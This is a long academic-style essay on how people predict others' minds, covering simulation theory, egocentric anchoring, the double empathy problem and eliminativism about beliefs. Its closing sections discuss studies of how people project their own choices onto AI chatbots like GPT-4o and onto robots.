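If people start from themselves and adjust in steps, they should take longer to reach answers further from their own. Tamir and Mitchell (2013) tested this in three studies in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*. Participants reported their own attitudes and judged another person's. When the other person was similar to them, participants took longer to give answers further from their own. The studies found no such relationship when the person was dissimilar. Tamir and Mitchell concluded that people start from themselves only when predicting people like them.

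Other researchers have found much the same pattern. In *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, slower ratings of other people's preferences were further from the participants' own. In *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*, Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) argue from eight experiments that people also start from themselves when judging people they already know.

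But slow answers can have a simpler cause than adjustment. Hutcherson (2019), in *Applying the DDM*, gives the example of someone choosing foods for herself and for another person. If she neither likes nor dislikes lettuce, she may say yes to it for herself and no for the other person by chance. She will also be slow both times, because she has little reason to favor either answer. If researchers sort her choices into "same" and "different", many of the "different" ones will therefore be slow, even if she made no adjustment.

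Hutcherson and two colleagues compared two models of how people choose food for someone else. In one, people begin with their own liking for a food and shift partway through to what they think the other person likes. In the other, they use the other person's likes from the start. Both models allow for chance variation, and the second did better for most participants. Brain recordings also supported the second model, because signals of a food's value appeared at about the same time whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else.

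These were yes-or-no choices about food, so they don't rule out adjustment when people judge attitudes, but they suggest that response times are weak evidence for it. They also raise a possibility that fits Goldman's account better than anchoring does. A predictor who chooses her pretend inputs first, for example by imagining that she dislikes lettuce, has no answer of her own to adjust. She may therefore predict a choice that differs from her own just as fast as one that matches it.

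### People like us and people unlike us

In a series of studies reported in 2004, Daniel Ames found that people projected their own mental states onto another person when that person seemed similar to them, and relied on stereotypes of the person's group when the person seemed different. This would fit well with a hybrid account in which people simulate others where their own minds are a good model and use general information where they are not.

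Later studies have cast doubt on this finding. Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, repeated Ames's work in four studies, and their participants projected onto targets regardless of how similar the targets seemed to them. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* reports a similar problem with Tamir and Mitchell's result. In two studies, as in Tamir and Mitchell's work, participants took longer to answer about a target the more their answer differed from the one they gave for themselves, but only when the target was similar to them. A third study found the same pattern for dissimilar targets too. People may project whenever they know little about someone, however different that person seems.

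In four studies reported in *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies*, Sened, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,136 people to guess the beliefs and preferences of celebrities, invented characters or their own acquaintances. They compared these guesses with the participants' own views, with stereotypes, and with what the participants knew about the particular person. People who felt similar to the target, or liked the target, relied more on their own views. Those who were more familiar with the target relied more on what they knew about that person. Participants relied more on stereotypes when they felt dissimilar to the target, as Ames would expect, but also when they liked the target a lot, which his account doesn't explain.

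Similarity therefore seems to matter, though less consistently than Ames thought. But even a perfect version of his result would not show that people simulate those who are like them, because a person's own taste is evidence about other people's. Suppose I have no idea what share of people like anchovies, and treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If I then find that I like them, I should raise my expected share from 1/2 to 2/3:

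∫ *p* · *p* d*p* ÷ ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

People can use themselves as a sample of one when judging what someone else thinks, without simulating anybody. They should give this sample more weight when the other person belongs to a group they belong to. Someone who reasoned entirely from general information would therefore project their own views onto others, and would do so more with similar people.

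This statistical defense does not work for the curse of knowledge. If I know where the violin is only because I read about Denise, my knowledge is no evidence about Vicki's beliefs, so letting it bias my judgment of what she thinks is a mistake. Studies of private knowledge are therefore a better test than studies of taste, even though the best estimate of the effect in them is rather small.

### A space of possible minds

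Most of these experiments concern differences in knowledge or opinion, and they provide less evidence about parameter differences such as caution. In *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) offer a way to think about parameter differences. They criticize mindreading research for concentrating on single mental states and for lacking a good account of why some people are better at mindreading than others, or of how the minds a person has met affect this ability.

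Their proposal draws on research on faces. According to one well-known theory, we represent each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces differ, such as the distance between the eyes. We are better at telling faces apart in regions of the space where we have seen many faces. Conway and colleagues suggest that we represent minds in a similar way, in a "Mind-space" with dimensions such as generosity or caution.

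A predictor would then have to locate the stranger in the space and work out what a mind in that location would do with 100 tokens. If she places the stranger low on generosity and high on caution, she might predict 10. She can misjudge how cautious the stranger is or what cautious people do with windfalls. Someone who has met only generous people may have trouble with both.

The proposal explains how people could correct for a parameter difference, but not whether they need a theory to do it. The predictor could use a generalization, such as that cautious people keep a reserve, to predict a gift from the stranger's location in the space. She could also use the location to set up a simulation, by imagining being that cautious and seeing what she decides. Either way, she needs information about which characteristics tend to go together and which clues reveal them. The space less clearly covers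 architectural differences. A predictor who has never heard of face blindness has no dimension on which to place the man who can't recognize his sister's face, since he doesn't differ from others in how cautious he is.

*Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* presents a test in which people watch recordings of mock job interviews. The recording stops at various points, and participants answer questions such as how the candidate would rate their own performance. The candidates and interviewers had answered the same questions at the time, so the researchers could check the participants' accuracy. This improves on tests in which the experimenter decides what a character in a story is thinking.

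The paper concludes that people represent the target's mind as well as individual mental states. Finding that people who judge personality well also judge mental states well isn't enough to support Mind-space, because a generally perceptive person would be good at both. A more convincing test would be to tell some participants that a candidate is anxious and others that the same candidate is confident, and see whether their predictions differ in the way Mind-space implies.

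Mind-space also has a rival account, which Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) propose in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*. They argue that researchers have spent too long asking whether people have the concepts needed for mindreading, and have neglected how well people use those concepts. Their account tries to explain differences between people in terms of performance. If they are right, two people might have the same map of other minds and still differ in how well they read a particular person at a particular moment.

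### When each side faces an unfamiliar mind

Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other, and called this the double empathy problem. Researchers had long attributed misunderstandings between the two groups to autistic people being bad at mindreading. *The social self* describes the double empathy problem as a breakdown in mutual understanding that can happen between any two people, but is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

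Simulation theory implies that two groups whose minds differ should predict each other badly and their own members better. The same should be roughly true if people instead use a theory that assumes by default that others are like them, since each group would rely on its own way of doing things wherever it lacked information about the other.

There is some evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. According to *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, studies have found that non-autistic people struggle to identify autistic people's mental states and overestimate their own helpfulness when communicating with them. *Do you feel me?* describes an experiment in which people passed information along a chain. Chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people passed it on more accurately than mixed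 chains, whose members also felt less rapport. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* cites several other studies in which autistic people got on as well with each other as non-autistic people did.

Much of this evidence is only indirectly about mindreading. Two people can enjoy each other's company without predicting each other well, and passing on a message depends on memory and conversational habits as well as on working out what someone thinks. Stress could also explain part of the pattern, because autistic people report feeling less stressed with other autistic people.

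*Do you feel me?* found that non-autistic observers were worse at recognizing emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people, as Milton would expect. But autistic observers were just as poor at recognizing the autistic expressions. This counts against a simple version of the idea that people read faces by using their own minds as models, because the autistic observers should then have had an advantage. Perhaps those expressions were harder for anyone to read, or perhaps autistic people differ too much from one another for one to be a good model of another.

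Autistic and non-autistic people could also both have difficulty understanding each other, but to different degrees. Autistic people spend much of their lives among non-autistic people, while many non-autistic people knowingly meet very few autistic people. If practice with unfamiliar minds helps, as Mind-space implies, autistic people should on average understand the other group better. Neither simulation nor a self-centred default predicts this unless we add a way of learning from experience.

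Corrections can go wrong when people interpret signals of rapport. Non-autistic pairs feel more rapport when they make more eye contact and give more small signs of attention, such as nodding. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, autistic pairs feel more rapport when they use fewer of these signals. A non-autistic person who sees an autistic colleague look away may therefore wrongly conclude that the colleague is bored. She could make this mistake by projecting what looking away would mean in her own case, or by applying the generalization that interested people look at you, which is roughly true of the people she knows but false of her colleague.

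### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use a situation that changes some predictors' own behaviour more than others'. Debt would work better than a missing fact, since most people would react to missing a fact in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben would each give 25 of their 100 tokens. If they had to repay a debt out of the money, Ann would give 15 and Ben 23. Both believe that debt usually lowers people's gifts by 5. The experimenter asks each of them to predict how much a stranger in debt would give, before either has made the decision in debt themselves.

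| | Gives without a debt | Gives with a debt | Predicts by simulation | Predicts from own gift and a theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 25 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Ben | 25 | 23 | 23 | 20 |

If Ann and Ben simulate the stranger, their predictions should differ as much as their own decisions would. If they start from their own gift and correct it with what they believe about debt, they should agree. The two explanations still predict different results if Ann and Ben correct too little. If they make a fraction *c* of the full correction, simulation gives 25 − 10*c* for Ann and 25 − 2*c* for Ben, while the theory gives 25 − 5*c* for both. Under simulation, their predictions agree only if *c* is zero, meaning they made no correction. Most of the experiments measured the size of the bias, which can't distinguish the two explanations.

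The experimenter would have to find out in advance what each of them believes about debt. Ann may have been in debt before, noticed how much less she gave, and formed a theory from her own case. She would then predict 15 without simulating. The experimenter could avoid this problem by using an effect that people don't know they are subject to, like the attachment to lottery tickets and mugs, but only if imagining the situation produces the effect.

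To test whether they are doing neither, the experimenter could add a question that has nothing to do with minds. Ann and Ben might first decide on their own gift, and then estimate how many tokens a randomly programmed machine gave out. If their estimates were drawn towards 25 as strongly as their predictions about people, the number itself would explain the effect.

It would also help to look at errors that take the predictor away from her own view. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argues that people rely on a theory to predict others, citing the mistakes they make, and her argument is most persuasive for errors of this kind. Ann would give 15 if she were in debt. If she predicts that a stranger in debt will give 5, and the stranger also gives 15, the most likely explanation is that she believes something false about people in debt, because she has neither let too much of her own perspective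 into the prediction nor fallen back on her own answer. The patient PF made a comparable mistake in answering "pizza" despite knowing about the scissors.

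## What could refute the theory used in the corrections?

If Ann predicts too small a gift because she is wrong about people in debt, evidence could show her the mistake, so her correction depends on something evidence can refute. But eliminativists need folk psychology to fail much worse than this. If Ann misjudged how much debtors want money, nobody would conclude that desires don't exist.

### Three things that evidence could overturn

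Suppose the predictor believes that older people are more cautious. She would give 25 tokens herself, but she predicts that a stranger of seventy will give 15. A large study then finds that people of seventy give away as much as people of thirty. She should stop subtracting 10 tokens for age, but she has no reason to stop thinking that the stranger has beliefs and desires. She will probably describe the result in those terms, by saying that older people are no keener to keep their money than younger people are.

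A general law linking mental states supports many more predictions than a single correction does. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, list some laws that nearly everyone accepts when asked. For example, if a woman believes that all scorpions are poisonous and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, she will typically come to believe that it is poisonous. If a law like this failed, people would have to rethink their predictions about every subject, but they could still think that beliefs exist. At least one plausible law has already failed, since people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake. Psychologists treated this as a discovery about beliefs, which last longer than most people expect.

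To refute the claim that beliefs and desires exist, evidence would have to show that nothing in people is enough like them. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon described a possible finding of this kind in 1990. In Stich's later summary of their argument, common sense treats propositional attitudes as "functionally discrete" states with content, which help to cause other attitudes. Suppose the stranger believes both that giving 20 tokens would ease their conscience and that it would impress the experimenter. We assume that one of these beliefs could have led to the gift while the other did nothing. In some neural network models of memory, every connection helps to store many pieces of information, so there may be no fact about which belief led to the gift. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that these models are incompatible with the commonsense view.

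Frances Egan replied in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) that folk psychology places no substantive constraints on how the mind is built. If she is right, such a network could have beliefs after all. When people ask for someone's real reason, they do seem to assume something about what goes on inside the mind, but it is hard to say how much.

Adam Morton, in a chapter also called *Folk Psychology*, suggests that people keep their general picture of the mind separate from the details they use to correct predictions. The general picture is a "category theory", most of which four-year-olds already have. In this theory, people have states that represent how things are, states that represent how they want things to be, and some way of getting from these to action. It leaves open how people reason, so wishful thinking is as likely as logic. Corrections belong to what Morton calls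 a "how-to manual", a loose collection of rough generalizations, unconnected facts and tricks that may work for only one person.

Morton presents this as speculation. If it is right, a predictor could discard most of her manual and keep the category theory, which has so little detail that hardly any failed prediction would count against it.

A single failed correction would be only weak evidence against the theory. But if corrections based on what people believe and want kept failing, while corrections based on hours of sleep or the level of some hormone worked well, we would have reason to doubt that beliefs and desires explain anything.

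### What a failed prediction leaves open

Suppose the stranger of seventy gives 40 tokens instead of the 15 that the predictor expected. She had chosen pretend inputs *j*, run them through her own decision-making *S*, and applied a correction *g*. Her error shows that something was wrong, but there are at least three possibilities:

- Her inputs were wrong. The stranger thinks the other player is a poor student, while she imagined someone comfortably off.
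- The stranger's mind isn't similar enough to hers. The stranger gives away two fifths of every windfall out of habit, without weighing anything up.
- Her correction was wrong, because older people aren't more cautious.

Pierre Duhem made a similar point about physics in 1906, when he argued that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis alone. Here both sides can use the uncertainty to their advantage. Simulation theorists can blame poor inputs for any failure, as they did with the lottery tickets. Eliminativists can blame folk psychology when the predictor merely didn't know which pages the stranger had read. Correct predictions are also hard to interpret, because two mistakes can cancel out. A predictor who underestimates how much the stranger wants the money but overestimates the stranger's caution may still get the number right.

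An experimenter can narrow down the fault by changing one thing at a time over many predictions. The simplest method is to tell only half the predictors how old the strangers are. If the uninformed predictors are about right on average and the informed ones guess too low, the fault lies in what people believe about age.

In 1995, Stich and Nichols suggested a way to test whether people use general beliefs about others to predict them. If we predict other people's reasoning purely by simulation, being misinformed about how people reason should not make our predictions less accurate. An experimenter could run the same test on gift predictions by teaching some predictors a false generalization about older people. If their predictions changed, they would be relying on general information about people, which could be false.

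To tell poor inputs from a poor correction, the experimenter can also have the predictors actually play the game. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| What the experimenter measures | Average number of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| What predictors imagine giving | 25 |
| What they predict that strangers of seventy will give | 15 |
| What predictors give when they really play | 30 |
| What strangers of seventy really give | 32 |

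The prediction is 17 tokens too low. Five of these come from poor inputs, because the predictors imagined giving 25 but really gave 30. The other 12 come from the correction. The strangers gave 2 tokens more than the predictors did, so the predictors should have added 2, but they subtracted 10.

This experiment would not show why the strangers gave slightly more. They may want money less, or they may want it just as much but decide differently. The experimenter would need further tests to tell these apart, such as changing the number of tokens or choosing predictors and strangers who are equally well off.

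General laws are much harder to test. Churchland's law linking desire and belief to action makes an exception for people with a competing desire. If someone says they want to be generous but keeps all 100 tokens, we can always suppose that the exception applied. The experimenter could ask people beforehand how much they want each thing, but if the law then seemed to fail, people might be bad at describing their desires. And if the experimenter infers people's desires from their choices, no choice could contradict the law.

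### A mechanism or a set of platitudes

The meaning of "folk psychology" also matters. Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish an "internal" sense, the stored knowledge people use to predict and explain behaviour, from an "external" sense, a set of platitudes people accept or a theory that organizes those platitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich and Nichols renamed these the "mindreading" and "platitude" senses in 2003.

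Folk psychology in the internal sense may not be the kind of thing that can be false. Stich and Ravenscroft explain why with Jerry Fodor's 1968 image of a little man in your head who ties your shoes by following a book of instructions. One instruction is to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. Such instructions can work well or badly, but they can't be true or false, because they aren't claims. The little man might have a second book that contains claims, for instance about how laces behave. If the mechanism behind mindreading has only a book of instructions, eliminativists can't call it a false theory. The same holds if it is a network whose information doesn't translate into any definite set of sentences.

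The predictor might follow an instruction to subtract 10 tokens whenever the stranger is over sixty-five. If older people give as much as anyone else, the instruction isn't strictly false, but it is a bad one, and evidence can show this. Stich and Ravenscroft add in a note that instructions may presuppose false claims. An instruction to lower the prediction when the stranger wants money badly seems to presuppose that people want things, so eliminativists could still object to it.

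The platitudes clearly can be false. David Lewis proposed to use them to define words such as "belief" and "desire". We first join the platitudes into one long theory, *T*, and replace each mental term with a variable. The result is a claim that exactly one set of states is related to one another, to perception and to behaviour in the ways that the platitudes describe:

∃!(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ) *T*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

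If some set of states fits the platitudes, "belief" names the state in it with the causes and effects we associate with belief. If none does, "belief" names nothing, as eliminativists claim. But Lewis allowed for some mistakes by requiring only that the states fit most of the platitudes. Even if "older people are more cautious" were a platitude, we could give it up and still use the rest to define belief.

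Eliminativists who attack the platitudes face other problems. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that there may be several equally simple ways to organize the platitudes into a theory, so it may be unclear which theory is supposed to be false. The platitudes may also have little to do with how people predict one another. Churchland's argument from the success of everyday predictions would then give no reason to think that the platitudes form a good theory, or even one that people use. What most people believe about the mind is also an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis made claims about this without doing the research to support them.

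Hybrid accounts restore a target for eliminativists in the internal sense, because on these accounts people use stored information to choose and correct the inputs. This target is smaller than the one Churchland had in mind, because the predictor can use her own decision-making instead of laws about how beliefs and desires lead to decisions. The rest is largely information about what people in various circumstances believe and want. Much of it could be wrong, but we could replace a false claim about what debtors want with a true one.

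In 1992 Stich and Nichols claimed that if simulation theory were right, it would undermine eliminativism. Stich withdrew this claim two years later, mainly because Ravenscroft had persuaded him that it conflated the two senses of "folk psychology". If people predict one another only by simulation, there is no folk psychology in the internal sense. But they still accept platitudes about the mind, and a theory built from these could still be seriously false. Stich and Ravenscroft therefore conclude only that eliminativists would then have to target the platitudes.

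### Does a pure simulator assume that beliefs exist?

A predictor who simulates a stranger who is exactly like her needs no corrections or laws. But she still runs her decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires and classifies the result as a decision. If beliefs, desires and decisions don't exist, she is wrong to judge that the stranger will decide to give 25 tokens, even if the stranger does hand over 25. So she seems committed to the existence of these states, even though she has no theory of how they work.

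Simulation theorists can reply that she doesn't need this commitment to simulate. On Goldman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, she needs concepts of mental states only at the last stage, when she attributes a state to the target. Until then she can use beliefs and desires without classifying them. If she only wants to know how many tokens the stranger will hand over, she can stop once she has the number. Gordon would add that even while playing the stranger, she only has to think about the tokens and the other player.

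This is a good answer for predictions of behaviour. But mindreading also includes attributing mental states, which requires her to classify them. Goldman answers that she recognizes her own decision by introspection, without needing a theory.

A story that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956 casts doubt on whether introspection is enough. He imagined ancestors of ours who could talk only about public things, such as trees and what people do. One of them, Jones, noticed that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and explained this by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. He taught the others this theory, and at first they applied it to themselves by observing their own behaviour. With practice they learned to report their thoughts directly, and so came to talk about their minds much as we do. But Stich and Ravenscroft point out that if Jones's theory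 was bad, these reports might all be false.

Sellars did not think this had really happened. The story shows that being able to report our beliefs without working them out from our behaviour doesn't guarantee that they exist, but it doesn't show that our own reports are false. The simulator has some further evidence, though. Something in her turned the pretend inputs into the number 25, and if she keeps predicting correctly, something similar probably happens in other people. Eliminativists would have to accept that these states exist but deny that they are beliefs, desires or decisions.

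Whatever the predictor assumes, simulation theorists themselves explain her success by saying that she has beliefs, desires and a system for making decisions. If none of these exist, simulation theory is false too, at least as its defenders state it.

### From a false theory to missing states

Even if folk psychology is seriously false, beliefs may still exist. Stich argued for eliminativism in 1983, but in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he rejected the inference that if a theory is false, the things it posits don't exist. He later credited William Lycan with pointing out in 1988 that this inference needs a further premise about how words refer to things.

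Most eliminativists assume, often without saying so, that a theoretical word refers to whatever fits the theory's description. If nothing even roughly fits the description of beliefs, "belief" refers to nothing. On a rival view inspired by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal and historical relation to people's use of it, even if they are wrong about what it is like. "Belief" could then refer to real states that folk psychology describes very badly.

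Even phlogiston is not a straightforward case. Philip Kitcher noted that when chemists used the word, they were often causally connected with oxygen. They were talking about something real, and were wrong about its nature, if that connection fixed what the word referred to, but they were talking about nothing if their description of phlogiston fixed it.

Michael Devitt, who also rejects the eliminativists' inference, thinks we can discover what reference is from clear cases, such as the relation between the word "cat" and cats. Stich replies that both views fit the clear cases, and that people disagree about the cases where the views differ. In one of Kripke's examples, a man called Schmidt proves a famous theorem, and Gödel gets the credit. If someone's only belief about "Gödel" is that he proved the theorem, the causal view implies that they are talking about Gödel, while the description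 view implies that they are talking about Schmidt. In a 2004 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues, most American participants gave answers that fit the causal view, while most participants in Hong Kong gave answers that fit the description view. This was only one study, but it would be strange if the existence of beliefs depended on which group we asked.

Stich's deeper objection is that a theory of reference would not settle the matter even if everyone agreed on it. Suppose we found that the word "belief" does not stand in some relation *R* to anything. To conclude that there are no beliefs, we would also need the following principle:

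If "belief" does not stand in relation *R* to anything, then beliefs do not exist.

Such a principle fails for endlessly many relations between words and things. Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 1998 that philosophers need a reason to think it holds for the relation they call reference, and that nobody has given one.

Frank Jackson answers that there must be a kind of reference suited to questions about what exists, and that we can find it by asking how words let people share their thoughts. Stich objects that he can go through the eliminativist's argument silently, so a theory of how public words get their reference from thoughts would not show what his own thoughts about beliefs refer to.

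This objection leaves a gap in the eliminativist's argument, but it doesn't show that beliefs exist. Eliminativists can still argue case by case, as chemists did with phlogiston, that nothing has even roughly the role folk psychology gives to beliefs. They would then have to show which of folk psychology's mistakes are serious enough to support that conclusion, and a false correction for age would surely not be one of them.

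In 1996 Stich thought it was still unclear whether a successful science could use beliefs and desires. He later wrote that several flourishing branches of psychology seem to do so, including research on errors of judgement and on how children come to understand minds. In 1983 he had expected all serious psychology to turn into computational theories, but it had not. But Robert Cummins had argued that when computational theories attribute content to mental states, they don't use the everyday notion of content. Stich thought it possible, though unlikely, that something similar was true of these other branches. If it were, their success would be weaker evidence that beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, exist.

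## How do people predict what an AI system will do?

Suppose a chatbot, instead of a stranger, decides how many of the 100 tokens to give away. The predictor has little idea what a chatbot tends to do with money, and she may doubt that it has any desires to simulate. *Position* (2024) quotes a 2007 passage in which Nicholas Epley and colleagues suggested that people judging an unfamiliar agent start from what they know best, themselves and human beings in general. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that people are used to imagining themselves in other situations, so their own minds are the most convenient model for anything that behaves in a complicated or ambiguous way.

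Self-projection means predicting that a target will choose as you would, while anthropomorphic projection means predicting that an AI system will choose as people on average do. The two can give different predictions. If you would give 50 tokens but think most people give about 25, you would predict 50 by self-projection and 25 by anthropomorphic projection.

### Choosing for a busy user

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) measured both kinds of projection. In January 2025 they recruited 300 adults in the United States, who first made nine choices for real money. Two were gambles, one was about how much extra money would make up for waiting another month, and four were versions of the dictator game. The last two were a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to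 two-thirds of the average guess.

The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when it faced the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a human user. They could read the chatbot's instructions, which described the user as busy and asked for an answer in a fixed format. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents.

The participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. He and colleagues also made the chatbot answer without working through the problem first.

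### Closer to people than to the model

To measure anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues compared three averages for each problem: what people chose (*X*), what people predicted (*P*) and what the model chose (*Y*). They called their measure relative prediction accuracy:

1 − |*P* − *Y*| ÷ (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

The measure is 0 if people predict that the model will choose exactly what people choose, and 1 if they predict exactly what the model chooses. In the basic dictator game, people gave 27.27 of their 100 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68, while GPT-4o gave 48.94. The prediction was 4.41 tokens from what people gave and 17.26 from what the model gave, so the measure is 1 − 17.26 ÷ (17.26 + 4.41), or about 0.20. This was the highest score among the nine problems.

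| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet some of 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens, 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Give some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
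| Give some of 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
| Give some of 100 tokens, each worth two to the receiver | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Give some of 100 tokens, each worth half to the receiver | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The score uses only distances, so it doesn't distinguish a small step towards the model from a small step away from it. A score of 0.15 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people went 15% of the way from the human average to the model's. In the first gamble, they went the wrong way. They bet 32 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would bet more, but it bet far less.

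Even where people's predictions shifted toward GPT-4o's actual choices, the shift may have had little to do with AI. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other people. In the basic dictator game, these participants gave 20.1 tokens and predicted that others would give 23.9, which was 3.8 too many. In the first experiment, people expected the chatbot to give 4.4 tokens more than people did. That gap is almost the same, and the gaps are also similar in the other three dictator games. So participants in the first experiment may have predicted what an ordinary person would give, overestimated how generous people are, and ended up slightly closer to GPT-4o by accident.

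Participants seem to have expected something different from a machine in the prisoner's dilemma. Those predicting the chatbot expected it to cooperate 6 percentage points less often than people did, whereas those predicting other people were off by only 1 point. The comparison is rough because the second group was older and less generous than the first.

The scores also depend heavily on which model the predictions are about. He and colleagues tested three other models from 2024 on the same problems. In the basic dictator game, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. The prediction of 31.68 therefore scores 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even someone who knew all four models well could not have predicted the right gift without knowing which model the question was about.

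Newer models have replaced all four, and a model that reasons before it answers may choose differently. He and colleagues accept that future models may behave more as people expect. That would raise the scores without people getting any better at predicting AI.

### Each person's own choice

Self-projection does not depend on what the model does, so He and colleagues expect this result to last longer. They tested whether people who chose differently from one another also made different predictions about the same chatbot. For each problem they fitted a line:

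prediction = *a* + *ρ* × (own choice − average choice)

Here *a* is the average prediction, and *ρ* is how much the prediction rises when a person's own choice rises by one. If people didn't project their own choices at all, *ρ* would be 0. In the basic dictator game, it was 0.35. On this line, someone who kept all 100 tokens predicted that the chatbot would give about 22, and someone who gave half predicted about 40. Across the nine problems, *ρ* ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

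Participants had made their own choices only minutes earlier, so they might have just repeated the numbers they remembered when making predictions. The study therefore also included a 200-token dictator game that participants made predictions about but never played. Their gifts in the 100-token game accounted for 18% of the variation in their predictions for the new game, while their bets in the two gambles accounted for 4% and 1%. This suggests that people projected their generosity and not just a number, although some could have remembered their earlier gift and doubled it.

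People projected their own choices onto the chatbot almost as much as onto other people. Averaged over the nine problems, *ρ* for the chatbot was 0.87 times *ρ* for people. A person's own choice is a sample of one from human choices, so it is some evidence of what other people will choose, but it is evidence about GPT-4o only if the model chooses somewhat like people do.

Experience with AI made little difference. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week had a *ρ* about 0.06 lower than the rest, which could easily be chance, and they were no more accurate. On Gordon's account, a predictor corrects her projections when they turn out wrong. These users had probably never seen a projection of this kind fail, because asking a chatbot to write emails doesn't show how many tokens it would give away.

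Such mistakes can do harm when people let an AI system choose for them. He and colleagues show mathematically that a better model can even leave its users worse off. Suppose a user has no time to study a decision, and her usual choice would be 10 tokens away from the best one. An AI system's choice would be 60 tokens away, but she expects only a fifth of its true error, or 12 tokens, so she makes the choice herself. The company then improves the system until its choice is only 40 tokens away. She now expects an error of 8 tokens, so she lets the system decide and ends up four times as far from the best choice as she would have been alone.

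### Simulating the chatbot or its user

These results fit both simulation and theory. A participant may have imagined holding the tokens, decided to give 30 and predicted that the chatbot would do the same. Or she may have believed that companies build AI to act like people, and then estimated what people do, using her own choice as evidence. He and colleagues mention this belief as a possible cause, but also suggest that people fall back on a simple default when a prediction is difficult, which might involve no thought about how the chatbot works.

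If people projected mainly because they believe that AI acts like people, those who hold this belief should project more. He and colleagues asked participants whether AI makes decisions similar to those of humans. Among those who agreed, *ρ* was only 0.03 higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. People may also rely on a tacit belief that they would not endorse in a survey.

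Another possible explanation is that participants simulated the user, not the chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to act for a user, so a participant could reasonably have thought that a good assistant does what its user wants. She may then have simulated the user to work out what that was. Her prediction would resemble her own choice even if she thought that the chatbot was nothing like her. This would be a hybrid process, because she would be using a theory about assistants to decide whom to simulate.

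An experimenter could adapt the test with Ann and Ben by telling participants that the user is deep in debt, and then asking them about a chatbot that keeps or gives away its own tokens, with no user to please. If participants stopped projecting their own choices, it would mean they had been simulating the user.

### Robot arms and computer opponents

Goldman's low-level simulation needs no theory about assistants, because seeing someone's movement or expression sets it off automatically. Researchers have tested whether machines set it off too. In 2003, James Kilner and colleagues asked people to move an arm up and down while watching another person move an arm from side to side. This made people's own movements less steady, but watching a robot arm make the same sideways movement did not. A year later, Yen Tai and colleagues found that part of the premotor cortex responded when people watched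 a human hand grasp an object, but not when a robot hand did it.

These results did not hold for all robots. In 2005, Erhan Oztop and colleagues found that a humanoid robot could disturb people's movements. In 2007, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues found that the brain areas associated with mirroring responded about as strongly to a robot's actions as to a person's. They suggested that earlier researchers had missed this because their robots kept repeating the same movement. So people probably do mirror some robots, depending on how the robots look and move. But Saxe's objection to the evidence about human faces applies here too, because people may not base their predictions on the movements they mirror. There is also no movement to mirror when a chatbot makes a decision about tokens.

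Other researchers have scanned people's brains while they played games against machines. In 2002, Helen Gallagher and colleagues had people play rock, paper, scissors against random moves that they believed came from either a person or a computer. An area in the middle of the frontal lobes, which is often active when people think about other minds, was more active when they believed they were playing a person. Sören Krach and colleagues (2008) had people play a prisoner's dilemma against a computer, a simple robot, a humanoid robot and a person. All four opponents played at random, but activity in the same frontal area, and in an area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, increased with how human the opponent seemed.

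People's beliefs about an opponent therefore seem to affect how much they think about its mind. However, the studies were small, and both brain areas are also active in tasks that don't involve other minds. Someone who applied a theory of the opponent's mind might use the same areas as someone who simulated it. The machines also couldn't hold a conversation, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that can.

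### Expecting a machine to reason better

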